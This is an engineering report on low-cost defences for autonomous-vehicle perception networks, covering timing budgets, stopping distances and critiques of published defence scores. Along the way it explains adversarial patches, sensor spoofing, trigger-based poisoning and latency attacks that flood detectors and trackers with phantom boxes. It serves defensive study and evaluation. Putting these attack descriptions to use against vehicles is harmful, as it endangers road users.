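# Low-cost defences for deep learning in production autonomous vehicles

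## How driving systems use deep learning and how it fails

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes under computer control for all or part of a trip. Current designs rely on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on example data instead of writing rules by hand. The networks detect vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and signs in sensor data, and in some recent cars one network also chooses the path. They work well in ordinary conditions, but a few stickers on a stop sign, fog, a low sun or an ambulance parked in the wrong place can make a network miss the sign. Researchers have built many defences against such failures. A carmaker has to choose defences that fit a fixed price, the spare capacity of a computer that is already busy and the fraction of a second available for each image. The chosen defences, from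 model training to the safe response after an alarm, make up the vehicle's defence stack.

How much a failure matters depends on the human driver's role. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (all driving, in all conditions). Nobody has reached Level 5, according to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Level 3 lets the driver look away under set conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the vehicle needs no human driver, but only within a defined area and under defined conditions. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the only system above Level 2 available to consumers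 is a Mercedes Level 3 system that works on certain roads in California and Nevada.

Mass-market driver assistance and driverless taxis therefore differ in their fallback, and usually in their hardware too. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, compare Waymo's Level 4 taxis, which carry cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points), with Tesla's cars, which drive on cameras alone. They put Waymo's hardware cost per vehicle at an order of magnitude above that of a comparable Tesla. Unlike a private buyer, a taxi company can spread that cost, and the cost of maintaining detailed maps, over paid trips. Hardware separates the two classes less clearly than fallback does, since Tesla's taxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 also ran on cameras alone, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote operators watching. A Level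 2 car can sound an alarm and hand over to the driver, provided the driver has time to react, but a Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself. This is why *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) gives deliberately caused misclassification the worst grade for controllability, the measure of how well a person could still avert the harm.

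### One stop sign, from camera to brake

A modular driving system works in separate stages. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), their review of 48 attack studies, that each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. An early error, such as failing to detect a stop sign, can therefore affect the braking.

The camera captures many images a second. An object detector, a deep network such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, turns each image into a list of detections, each with a bounding box, a class label (such as "stop sign") and a confidence score from 0 to 1. A higher score usually means the label is more likely to be right, but a wrong label can also get a high score.

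The raw list needs cleaning. Suppose the detector returns three boxes around the sign, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.40, and a fourth box around a red awning, with a score of 0.12. A confidence threshold of 0.25 discards the awning. The other three boxes describe one sign, so many detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Here, only the box with a score of 0.92 is left. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Some newer detectors, such as the DETR family, do not use non-maximum suppression.

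Both operations take little computation, and a defender can adjust either one. If a sticker lowers the sign's score to 0.20, the sign disappears from the output even though the detector produced a box for it. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 brings back the sign, but also the awning. The deleted duplicates are also informative, because the detector tends to produce several overlapping boxes for a real object.

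The surviving box goes to a tracker, which links detections across frames. A common design uses a Kalman filter to predict from past motion where the box should appear next, matches that prediction to a nearby detection, and corrects the estimate. Trackers typically accept a new object only after several detections and drop it only after several misses in a row, so a single bad frame has little effect.

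Sensor fusion comes next in vehicles with more than one kind of sensor. Late fusion runs a detector on each sensor's data and merges the results, for example by projecting a lidar box into the camera image and treating it and the camera's box as one object if their IoU is high enough. Early fusion combines the data before detection, which takes more computation and precise calibration. Either method helps only partly with the stop sign, because lidar can confirm that a flat plate stands at the roadside, but the system needs the camera to tell what the plate means.

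The planner then decides to stop at the line, and the controller turns that plan into braking. Whether the car can still do so is a matter of distance. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the formula

stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

with the distance in metres, the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction coefficient f. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction, the result is about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The detector's computing time forms part of r, so every slow defence lengthens the first term.

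### The end-to-end alternative

An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one network that maps sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez say the commercial shift towards end-to-end models began in 2024 with version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network trained on data from Tesla's fleet. These models are attractive partly because of the weaknesses of the modular design, which, according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), include errors that accumulate from module to module and goals that differ between modules. End-to-end systems also have fewer components, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts the difficulty of interpreting them as a significant drawback.

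A pure end-to-end model outputs no bounding box for a stop sign, so a defender has no confidence score to threshold and no track to check. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes some designs that skip intermediate perception and others that learn object detection or depth estimation as a side task. A monitor can read those side outputs, but nothing guarantees that the trajectory depends on them. Models with a language component can also process text on signs, which gives an attacker another way to attack them.

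### Failures that nobody intends

Vassilev and colleagues measured how weather and obstruction affect stop-sign detection. They drove a simulated car at 30 mph towards a sign in 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction, then in 1,056 harsher or more varied ones. They ran five detectors on each image, set any score below 0.20 to zero, and checked whether the mean of the five scores reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m. In clear weather with an unobstructed sign, the mean reached 0.75 well before that point. In clear weather with an ambulance parked partly in front of the sign, the mean was effectively zero at 25.55 m and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m. With the same ambulance at night in rain, the mean rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and recovered too late for the car to stop in time. Fog and a low sun impaired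 detection more than any other weather setting.

Two drives in a real, human-driven car gave similar patterns. At 25 mph, with a person standing in front of part of the sign, all five detectors scored the sign near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m. The detectors agreed throughout, so a defence that relies on disagreement between models would not have raised an alarm. The exact distances should not carry over to production cars, because the detectors were trained on general everyday photographs and the simulator renders weather crudely. The finding that confidence can collapse after it has risen is more likely to carry over.

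Production cars also have natural failures. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began a preliminary evaluation of how Tesla's FSD copes with reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles and conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* lists nine incidents, one of them fatal and two with injuries, and six more crashes under examination. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software that should detect a degraded camera view and warn the driver also did so too late or not at all. According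 to Tesla's analysis, a later update to that software might have affected three of the nine incidents. The inquiry was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data, such as an overturned trailer or a sign design from another country. Rare objects like these are harder to list than weather conditions. More training data reduces the number of such inputs but can't eliminate them, because nobody can collect every possible road scene.

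### Failures that somebody causes

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on models by when they happen. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. A poisoning attack plants bad examples in the training data, often so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Khan and colleagues mention an attack on lane detection that uses traffic cones as the trigger. The two types need different defences, because a filter in the car runs too late to remove poisoned training examples, and clean training data does not prevent evasion attacks such as printed stickers.

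Evasion attacks on the road include adversarial patches and sensor spoofing. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern designed to make a vision model miss or misread an object. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists patterns on clothing, textures projected onto traffic signs, and patches that look like road stains. Sensor spoofing sends false signals into the sensor, as when a laser adds points to a lidar scan. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 involve interfering with the input in one of these ways. Some attacks aim to slow the system rather than make it less accurate, by flooding the tracker with false boxes until it falls behind. A defence whose workload grows with the number of detections can also become a target.

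An attack's effect depends on its aim as well as its method. A hiding attack removes a real object from the system's output, so the car drives on. A creating attack adds an object that does not exist, and the car may brake hard, which Kim and Kaur warn can injure passengers. Defending against one type can make the other easier. A higher confidence threshold suppresses phantom objects but makes real ones easier to hide. A rule that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle makes real objects harder to hide but lets more phantom ones trigger braking. Other attacks change a label, so that the system mistakes one sign for another, or shift the lane markings it detects.

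Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and trained weights, and can compute which change to the image lowers the score fastest. A black-box attacker has no such access, so they try inputs and watch the results, or design the attack on a similar model in the hope that it transfers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Khan and colleagues found that published black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while work on lidar and radar tends to assume white-box knowledge. A printed pattern that transfers between models is therefore the easiest threat to reproduce. Any of these attackers may or may not know about the defence. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive, and a defence tested only against attackers unaware of it has not been tested thoroughly.

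### Reading the numbers

Attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the attack achieves its stated effect, and the two measures can give different results. For example, a detector might miss a patched stop sign in 60 of 100 frames, but the car might still stop in nine of ten drives because it only needs to detect the sign in a few frames. The success rate would be 60% per frame and 10% per trial.

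Accuracy on untampered images, or clean accuracy, needs its own measure, and for detectors the standard one is mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 1. Suppose the test images contain four stop signs and the same detector returns five boxes. Ranked by confidence, they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, where "right" means sufficient overlap with a real sign. At each correct box, take the share of boxes so far that were right: 1, 1 and 0.75. The fourth sign never turns up and counts as 0. The average over four signs is 0.69. If cars, the only other class, score 0.81, the mAP is 0.75. (Benchmarks differ in the details, and some average over several overlap requirements.)

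Latency is the time from an input's arrival to the model's output. Suppose an undefended detector has a baseline inference time, λ, of 30 ms per image. Adding a filter cuts an attack's per-frame success rate from 60% to 20%, but it also lowers mAP from 0.75 to 0.73 and brings the whole pipeline to 5λ, or 150 ms. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car travels another 1.6 m in the extra 120 ms before the brakes can respond. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many of the 60 frames in every 100 missed without it would have led to a missed stop.

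Often, very few detection errors change how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. They fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and standard controllers. The test was closed-loop, meaning the car's actions changed what its sensors received next. The attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of frames, but in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph they never made the car cross the stop line, because the tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

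The highest figure, 71%, also overstates the patch's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges in an attack on YOLOv2, an old detector. In the team's own tests, YOLOv2 never detected the sign beyond 20 m, even without the patch. Averaged over the same ranges, it missed the clean sign about 66% of the time, so the patch added about five percentage points.

These results do not show that patches are harmless. The true violation rate could be several per cent and still produce no violations in thirty runs. The simulation also dropped detections at random, whereas real misses probably cluster, and a tracker deletes an object only after a cluster of misses. An earlier review, *SoK* (2022), found that at 10 mph a hiding attack can suppress detection of the sign for enough consecutive frames that the tracker deletes it. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the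 car's braking distance and the sizes at which the sign appears in the image, the violation rate rose by around 70%. The result to look for is therefore the system-level effect, meaning what an error does to the vehicle's behaviour. Such results are scarce. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started from 9,748 search results and ended with 21 highly relevant papers on attacks at that level.

### Lightweight and scalable

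A defence is lightweight if it adds little to the cost of each vehicle's sensors and uses little time, memory and power on the onboard computer, which also has other tasks to run. A defence that is expensive to train can still be lightweight, because the manufacturer pays for training once and uses the result in every car, whereas an extra camera has to be bought for each one.

A defence is scalable if it keeps working across models, places and fleets without being re-engineered for each one. A filter tuned to one detector's confidence scores may need retuning after the next software update. A check against a detailed map works only where somebody maintains the map, so it suits a taxi fleet in one city better than a million private cars. A low-cost defence is not always scalable. For example, adjusting a threshold costs almost nothing per vehicle but may work for only one version of one model.

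## Setting requirements and a computing budget

Before choosing defences, an engineer needs to know how much time, memory and power the vehicle can spare, and what other requirements a defence must meet. Published reviews list requirements but give few comparable figures for the resources defences use. Individual experiments provide such figures, but these need some conversion before they apply to a car with several cameras and one busy computer.

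### What the reviews find missing

*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review from Lancaster University (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), makes the most detailed attempt to judge defences by a vehicle's needs. The reviewers searched five databases, found 1,041 records and kept 237 papers after removing duplicates and unsuitable work. Of these, 115 concern defences, but only 33 of those deal specifically with autonomous systems, a category that includes drones and robots as well as cars. The other 82 come from general computer vision, where researchers usually test on fixed sets of images without a vehicle's time limits.

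The team describes several gaps that matter to anyone planning a production car. Researchers test most defences in a narrow range of physical conditions. The strongest methods, especially certified defences (which carry a mathematical guarantee) and those that combine sensors, often need a lot of computing. Few methods that protect perception also protect planning or control, and methods that flag suspicious inputs often fail on kinds of attack they were not designed for. The team recommends that every paper on a defence report its runtime overhead, loss of frame rate, graphics processor (GPU) memory use and accuracy, all on standard datasets and attacks. Without these figures, a reader cannot tell which of two defences from different papers needs less computing.

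Another systematic review, by Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2024), covers attacks on image classifiers in driving systems, along with preventive and reactive defences. According to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, it covers only perception and does not trace an attack's effects into planning and control. Its focus on classifiers also makes it less useful for estimating computing needs. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector has to find every object in it, so a runtime measured on a classifier is a poor guide to the runtime on a detector.

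Khan and colleagues (2026) review how errors pass from one stage of the driving system to the next, and *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reviews attacks that slow a model down instead of making its output wrong. The Lancaster requirements do not fully cover these latency attacks, because they require a quick response but set no maximum response time.

### Four requirements and one score

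The first of the Lancaster requirements is real-time response, meaning that a defence has to spot and counter an attack before the vehicle makes a safety-critical decision on the tampered input. Adaptability means coping with new attacks without complete retraining. Interpretability means producing outputs that a human operator can understand and check, and resource efficiency means running on limited computing power and energy. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rate six families of defence against these requirements:

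| Family | Real-time response | Adaptability | Interpretability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (training on attacked images) | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Input pre-processing (filtering the image first) | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Model ensembles (combining several models) | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Detection mechanisms (flagging suspicious inputs) | High | Moderate | High | Moderate |
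| Certified defences | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |
| Unified frameworks (combining detection with recovery) | High | High | High | Moderate |

They then score 30 individual defences, half from general computer vision and half designed for autonomous systems. Each defence gets a mark from 0 to 1 on each requirement, and the overall score is

score = 5 × (R + A + I + E) / 4

where R, A, I and E are the marks for real-time response, adaptability, interpretability and efficiency. The team rounds the result to the nearest half.

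A rubric defines the marks. For real-time response, a method gets 0 if it can only process images in batches, 0.25 if it has high latency, 0.5 if it has "optimized inference only", and 1 if it runs in real time on a small onboard computer. For efficiency, it gets 0 for high overhead, 0.25 if it depends on a GPU, 0.5 if it can be deployed with some tuning, and 1 if it is lightweight and runs on the vehicle's own hardware. Adaptability ranges from a static model (0) to robustness against unseen attacks (1), and interpretability from a black box (0) to an explanation in terms of recognisable features or examples (1). SpecGuard, which helps a vehicle recover from sensor attacks, gets 1, 1, 0.5 and 1 on these criteria, or 4.375 out of 5, which rounds to 4.5.

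The scores run from 1 to 5. Fifteen of the 30 defences score 4 or more, and 11 of those 15 were designed for autonomous systems. Even so, the review concludes that only a minority of methods come close to a balanced profile that is ready for deployment.

### Problems with the scores

Averaging the four marks lets a high mark offset a failure. A defence with 0 for real-time response and full marks for everything else would score 3.75, which the team rounds to 4. It would tie with Segment-and-Complete, a patch-removal method that runs on a vehicle-sized computer. A clear explanation is useless if it arrives after the car has passed the stop sign. It makes more sense to treat time and computing power as limits that every defence must meet, and to compare adaptability and interpretability only among those that do.

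Some individual marks are also hard to justify. The summary table rates certified defences moderate for speed and low for adaptability, yet the appendix gives one of them, PatchCleanser, full marks for both and a total of 4.375. With 0.5 for moderate and 0.25 for low, the total would be 2.8. The appendix supports the adaptability mark with the figure "83.9% certified", but in *PatchCleanser* (2021) 83.9% is the clean accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The certified accuracy is 62.1%. This is the share of images that the model is guaranteed to label correctly wherever an attacker places a square patch covering 2% of the image, and whatever the patch shows. A high mark for adaptability could still be argued for, because the guarantee covers patches that nobody has designed yet, though not larger ones.

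The mark for speed is more doubtful because the "18 ms masking" listed in the appendix may not include the time PatchCleanser takes to run the classifier. Its default version runs the classifier on at least 36 copies of each image, each with a different area masked. Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must be larger to be sure of covering the patch. Under the formulas in *PatchCleanser*, going from 36 masks to 9 on an image 224 pixels wide enlarges each mask from 64 to 96 pixels a side, which hides more of the picture and is likely to reduce accuracy. PatchCleanser protects classifiers, so an engineer would have to adapt it for a stop-sign detector.

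PAD, which finds patches and blacks them out, is the only defence to score 5. The appendix lists it at 11 ms and 0.9 W. The pipeline in *PAD* (2024) compares neighbouring parts of the image, recompresses the image at several quality settings, and uses the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network, to outline every region. The listed time and power seem low for that much computation, although an engineer could substitute a smaller segmentation network. The 96.4% mAP given as evidence of PAD's adaptability matches its result on one detector against a small square of noise. On a different detector, YOLOv5s, *PAD* reports an mAP of 42% against one natural-looking patch, up from 36% without the defence.

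Other discrepancies matter less. Two defences score lower in the main table than in the appendix (3 against 3.75, and 2.5 against 3.125). The reviewers' own framework, UNICAD, gets 0.75 for adaptability, a level the rubric does not define. Its overall score of 3.5 would have been 3 with an adaptability mark of 0.5, or 4 with a mark of 1.

The timings behind the scores come from different computers, so a difference of a few milliseconds between two defences means little. The appendix lists 2.3 seconds per image for DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model (a network that removes noise in many small steps). *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about 200 ms. DiffPure is too slow for a moving car on either figure, but an elevenfold difference could determine whether a faster method is usable. Engineers can therefore use the scores to find candidates, but they still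 have to time each one on the computer that will go into the car.

### Development cost and cost per vehicle

The Lancaster table rates adversarial training low for efficiency because it takes a lot of computing and memory during training, but that work isn't repeated in each car. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several defences on the YOLOv8 detector and on OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system. Models retrained with adversarial training needed no extra processing time. Simple image filters took about 20 ms per image, and repairing an image with a diffusion model took one to two seconds. Adversarial training would get the highest mark for efficiency if the rating were based on computing in the vehicle.

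Which defence is cheaper depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose retraining costs $200,000 and adds nothing to the cost of each car, while another defence costs nothing to develop but needs a computer that is $5 more expensive. For a test fleet of 1,000 cars, the more expensive computers add $5,000 in total and are the better choice. For a million cars they add $5 million, and retraining is far cheaper.

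Development costs recur, though, because each new detector needs new adversarial training and tests. A manufacturer that updates its software four times a year may pay for these four times a year. Retraining can also reduce accuracy in every car. In *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), training a detector on patched stop signs lowered its mAP on clean images from 0.562 to 0.539. An estimate for a defence should therefore list development costs, costs per vehicle and lost accuracy separately.

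### A budget in milliseconds and metres

Wu and colleagues provide the most useful timings because they ran several defences on the same detector and reported each defence's time as a multiple of the baseline inference time, λ. Their detector, YOLO-small, processed 66.9 images a second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, so λ is about 15 ms.

The defences they timed work in very different ways. Gradient smoothing blurs areas with unusually sharp changes in brightness. Segment-and-Complete looks for patches and removes them. JPEG compression discards fine detail to try to remove the attack too. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image. AdROD, the team's own defence, generates an ensemble of varied detectors, either for every image or only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes.

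The table converts their multiples into time, using λ = 14.95 ms, and into the distance a car covers in that time at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s). It also compares the times with a 100 ms perception deadline, which Wu and colleagues take from a 2018 study of driving computers by Lin and colleagues.

| Defence | Multiple of λ | Time per image | Distance at 40 km/h | Within 100 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or adversarial training | 1 | 15 ms | 0.17 m | Yes |
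| AdROD on demand, idle | 1.03 | 15 ms | 0.17 m | Yes |
| Gradient smoothing | 1.1 | 16 ms | 0.18 m | Yes |
| AdROD on demand, active (average) | 5.08 | 76 ms | 0.84 m | Yes |
| Segment-and-Complete | 5.6 | 84 ms | 0.93 m | Yes |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 100 ms | 1.11 m | Borderline |
| AdROD on every image (ten detectors) | 13.11 | 196 ms | 2.18 m | No |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 1,444 ms | 16.0 m | No |

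ObjectSeeker's 16 m is nearly twice the 8.5 m a car needs to brake from 40 km/h on dry asphalt, according to the stopping-distance formula given earlier. The other distances are for a single image, and a planner usually waits for several, so most of them are less harmless than they look.

Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h on wet asphalt first detects a stop sign 30 m before the line. Braking takes 25.6 m, which leaves 4.4 m, or about 400 ms, for everything that happens before the brakes act. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the car began to stop only after detecting the sign in three images. If the computer processes images one at a time and takes 100 ms for each, the third result arrives after 300 ms, leaving about 100 ms for the planner and the brakes. At 196 ms per image, the third result arrives after 588 ms, when the car has travelled 6.5 m and can no longer stop before the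 line.

#### How far to trust the multiples

The multiples are approximate. AdROD's measured frame rates work out to 185 ms per image for the continuous version and 72 ms for the active on-demand version, slightly less than the table's figures. The idle version ran at 68.7 images a second, faster than the undefended detector. That cannot be a real gain, so differences of a few per cent are probably noise.

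Wu and colleagues use λ so that the comparison does not depend on the device. That works only if a better computer speeds up the defence and the detector by the same factor. JPEG compression took 6.7λ because the encoding ran on the CPU, while detectors normally run on the GPU. With a faster GPU and the same CPU, detection would take less time but compression would take just as long, so the multiple would rise. A hardware JPEG encoder might reduce it sharply.

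For gradient smoothing, a multiple of 1.1 implies an extra 1.5 ms per image, but Sun and colleagues measured an extra 10.7 ms when they added the same kind of filter to a different driving model. Both figures fit a 100 ms budget for one camera, but with several cameras the difference could determine whether the filter fits.

#### Choosing the deadline

The deadline is also debatable. Sun and colleagues judge defences against a driving system that runs 20 times a second, which allows 50 ms per cycle. Segment-and-Complete and the active ensemble no longer meet that deadline, and only the defences in the first three rows of the table do.

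A car can miss computing deadlines and still stop at a sign. Wu and colleagues simulated an overloaded computer by running perception less often while the controls still updated 20 times a second. With either version of AdROD, cars approaching a patched stop sign at 20 to 30 km/h missed almost no stops at any perception rate tested. At 40 km/h, the continuous version missed none, but the on-demand version missed more when perception ran only 5 to 10 times a second, because the tracker had too few images to detect quickly that the sign had vanished. A car that only parks itself can therefore use a slower defence than one that drives at city speeds.

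That experiment changed how often results arrived, which is different from how old they were. A computer that works on several images at once can deliver 20 results a second, each 150 ms old, so a requirement should limit both the interval between results and the age of each result when the planner uses it.

### Eight cameras and one computer

The timings so far assume one camera. Suppose a car has eight, and its computer processes their images one after another. Undefended detection then takes 120 ms, which already exceeds the 100 ms deadline. Gradient smoothing on every camera brings the total to 132 ms if detection with smoothing takes 1.1λ per image, or about 205 ms if smoothing adds the 10.7 ms per image that Sun and colleagues measured. Segment-and-Complete on every camera brings it to 670 ms.

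An engineer can reduce the time needed to process camera images in several ways. A GPU can often process images faster in a batch than one by one. The detector can work at a lower resolution, although this makes small and distant signs harder to find. The computer can also process images from some cameras less often than from others.

For example, in every 100 ms cycle the computer could process one image from the front camera and one from each of four other cameras, rotating through the other seven. Five images take 75 ms, which leaves 25 ms for other work, and each side or rear camera gets an update about every 175 ms. If a patched sign activates AdROD's ensemble on the front camera, the ensemble recovers the sign but takes 76 ms on average for that image, so only one other image fits into the cycle. Each of the other seven cameras then gets an update every 700 ms, in which time a car at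 40 km/h travels almost 8 m.

The engineer therefore has to budget for everything that can run at the same time, including the planner and any other networks, rather than for each defence separately, and decide in advance which task to scale back if the total is too high. Slower updates from the rear camera may be acceptable on an empty road but not during a lane change.

### The slowest image

An average processing time can hide images that miss their deadline. At ten images a second, one camera produces 36,000 images in an hour of driving. If the system meets its deadline 99% of the time, 360 of them are late. These do little harm if they are spread over the hour, but if they cluster, perhaps because crowded scenes take longer to process, the tracker may lose an object when the road is busiest.

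AdROD's on-demand version shows how far the average can be from the worst case. When the ensemble is active, it runs its detectors one at a time and stops once it has recovered every missing object. Wu and colleagues give the total cost as

time = (1.21k + 1.03) × λ

where k is the number of detectors it runs, up to ten. The average of 5.08λ corresponds to between three and four detectors. If all ten run, the cost is 13.13λ, or 196 ms, which is as slow as the continuous version. A limit of four detectors would hold the worst case to 88 ms on the Xavier, while a fifth would take it to 106 ms. The limit would presumably leave some attacked objects unrecovered, so an engineer who sets one has to measure the attack success rate again.

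The ensemble is most likely to run all ten detectors when there is no real object to recover. If the base detector briefly reports an object that does not exist, the on-demand version treats its disappearance as suspicious and searches for it. Wu and colleagues explain that such searches usually fail and that the system eventually switches the ensemble off. An attacker could try to trigger these searches by briefly projecting a phantom object. AdROD is designed only for attacks that hide real objects, so its results do not show how well it would handle such an attack.

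Other software on the same computer also affects the slowest case. The detector usually runs alone in a laboratory benchmark, but in a car it competes with the planner, other networks and the recording of sensor data for processor time and memory access. A chip may also slow down when it gets hot. Timing tests therefore need to run the complete software on the production computer, at the highest temperature the manufacturer allows and in crowded scenes. The requirement should be based on a high percentile of the running time or, better, a proven upper bound, with the average only as extra information.

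The system also needs a rule for when the defence's results arrive late. One option is to send the base detector's result to the planner straight away and add the defence's corrections if they arrive in time, so that a slow defence never delays ordinary detection. But an attacker who can slow the defence down can then stop its corrections from being used, so the system should treat repeated late results as an alarm.

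### Attacks that overload the computer

Some attackers deliberately try to slow the detector down. They usually target non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. It compares boxes in pairs, so its worst-case computation grows with the square of the number of boxes, as *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) notes. Going from 100 boxes to 10,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to about 50 million.

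*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes two attacks that exploit this. Phantom Sponges uses a single pattern that works on many images to make the detector produce large numbers of phantom boxes. It leaves the real detections in place, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss it. Overload uses a similar approach, and its designers report a tenfold increase in the time to process one image. On the Xavier, that would raise the time from 15 ms to 150 ms, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 m. Many of these attacks alter the digital image, which on a car would require access to the camera's data, but *TrackFlood* (2026) also mentions physical versions that use a projector.

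Newer detectors that do not need non-maximum suppression avoid this bottleneck, and their networks do the same amount of computation for every image. *TrackFlood* shows that an attacker can still make them report large numbers of phantom objects, which then overload the tracker. The size of the overload depends on how strong the attack is, how crowded the scene is and where the confidence threshold is set. One such detector, RT-DETR, has a fixed limit on the number of objects it can output. It was the hardest to flood in sparse scenes but caused the greatest overload in dense ones. Switching to a detector of this type therefore moves the problem to the tracker.

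A defence can add to the computing load. A lower confidence threshold lets more phantom boxes through, and an ensemble that pools the boxes from ten detectors before removing duplicates could have ten times as many boxes and up to a hundred times as many pairs to compare.

The simplest protection is a fixed limit on the number of boxes or tracks that each stage accepts. Engineers of real-time systems call this admission control, and *TrackFlood* considers it as a way to restore a firm bound on processing time. It adds very little computation. But if the system keeps the 300 boxes with the highest scores, and an attacker creates 300 phantoms that score higher than a real pedestrian, the limit removes the pedestrian. Reserving places for objects that the system is already tracking, or for objects in the car's path, would make this attack harder. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*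 goes further and calls for duplicate removal that always takes the same time, which would also stop attackers from learning about the detector's output by measuring how long it takes.

An assessor can test for these weaknesses without inventing new attacks, because the code for four existing ones is public. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a testing framework called EVADE has applied them to 15 versions of YOLO on seven hardware platforms. A flood of boxes that overwhelms one processor may barely slow another, so the assessor should run the attacks on the production car's own computer, with every defence switched on, and record the longest processing time for an image as well as the average.

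### Memory, power and the price of a bigger computer

A defence that meets its deadline can still need too much memory. AdROD generates its detectors with a second network, called a hypernetwork. In its standard form, a hypernetwork for YOLO-small has 635 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Wu and colleagues reduced this to about 10 million by having the hypernetwork generate only small changes to an existing detector. At two bytes per parameter, this cuts the memory needed from about 1.3 GB to 20 MB. The larger version might fit on a development computer, but in a car it would have to share memory with every other network.

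Figures for power are scarcer and less reliable. The Lancaster appendix lists values from 0.9 W for PAD to 16 W for a method that flags unfamiliar inputs, but it is unclear whether these include the detector. Even 16 W has little effect on range, since an hour at that power uses about as much energy as an electric car needs to drive 100 m. Heat is a bigger problem because the computer sits in a closed housing, and a chip that overheats slows down and starts to miss its deadlines.

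The Jetson AGX Xavier came out in 2018, and carmakers now use faster chips, such as Nvidia's Orin and Thor. If λ fell to a quarter of its value on the Xavier, eight undefended cameras would take 30 ms instead of 120 ms. Adding Segment-and-Complete to the front camera alone would bring the total to 47 ms, within even the stricter 50 ms budget, but adding it to all eight would bring the total to 167 ms. ObjectSeeker would need 361 ms for a single image. These figures hold only if the detector stays the same size, but manufacturers often use a faster chip to run a larger network, which uses up the time a defence would need.

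Chipmakers and carmakers rarely publish the prices they agree on, so a cost estimate usually has to start from a supplier's quotation. The cost depends mainly on whether the defence fits into computing capacity that the car already has. If it does, the extra hardware cost per car is close to zero. If it exceeds that capacity by even a few milliseconds, the manufacturer has to shrink another network, accept slower updates or buy a more powerful computer for every car. At an extra $100 per computer, a fleet of a million cars would cost $100 million more. If a defence only just exceeds the computing budget, running it on fewer cameras or less often is usually worth trying before paying for new hardware.

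## Deciding which threats matter on the road

An engineer with the budget for only a few defences can rank threats by tracing each error through the rest of the vehicle, checking whether later images correct it, what the planner does if they don't, and whether the car or its driver still has time to react. Per-frame attack success rates are a poor guide to which threats matter. Two of the most informative studies of this kind come from the same research group, which tested sign attacks in simulation in 2023 and on production cars a year later.

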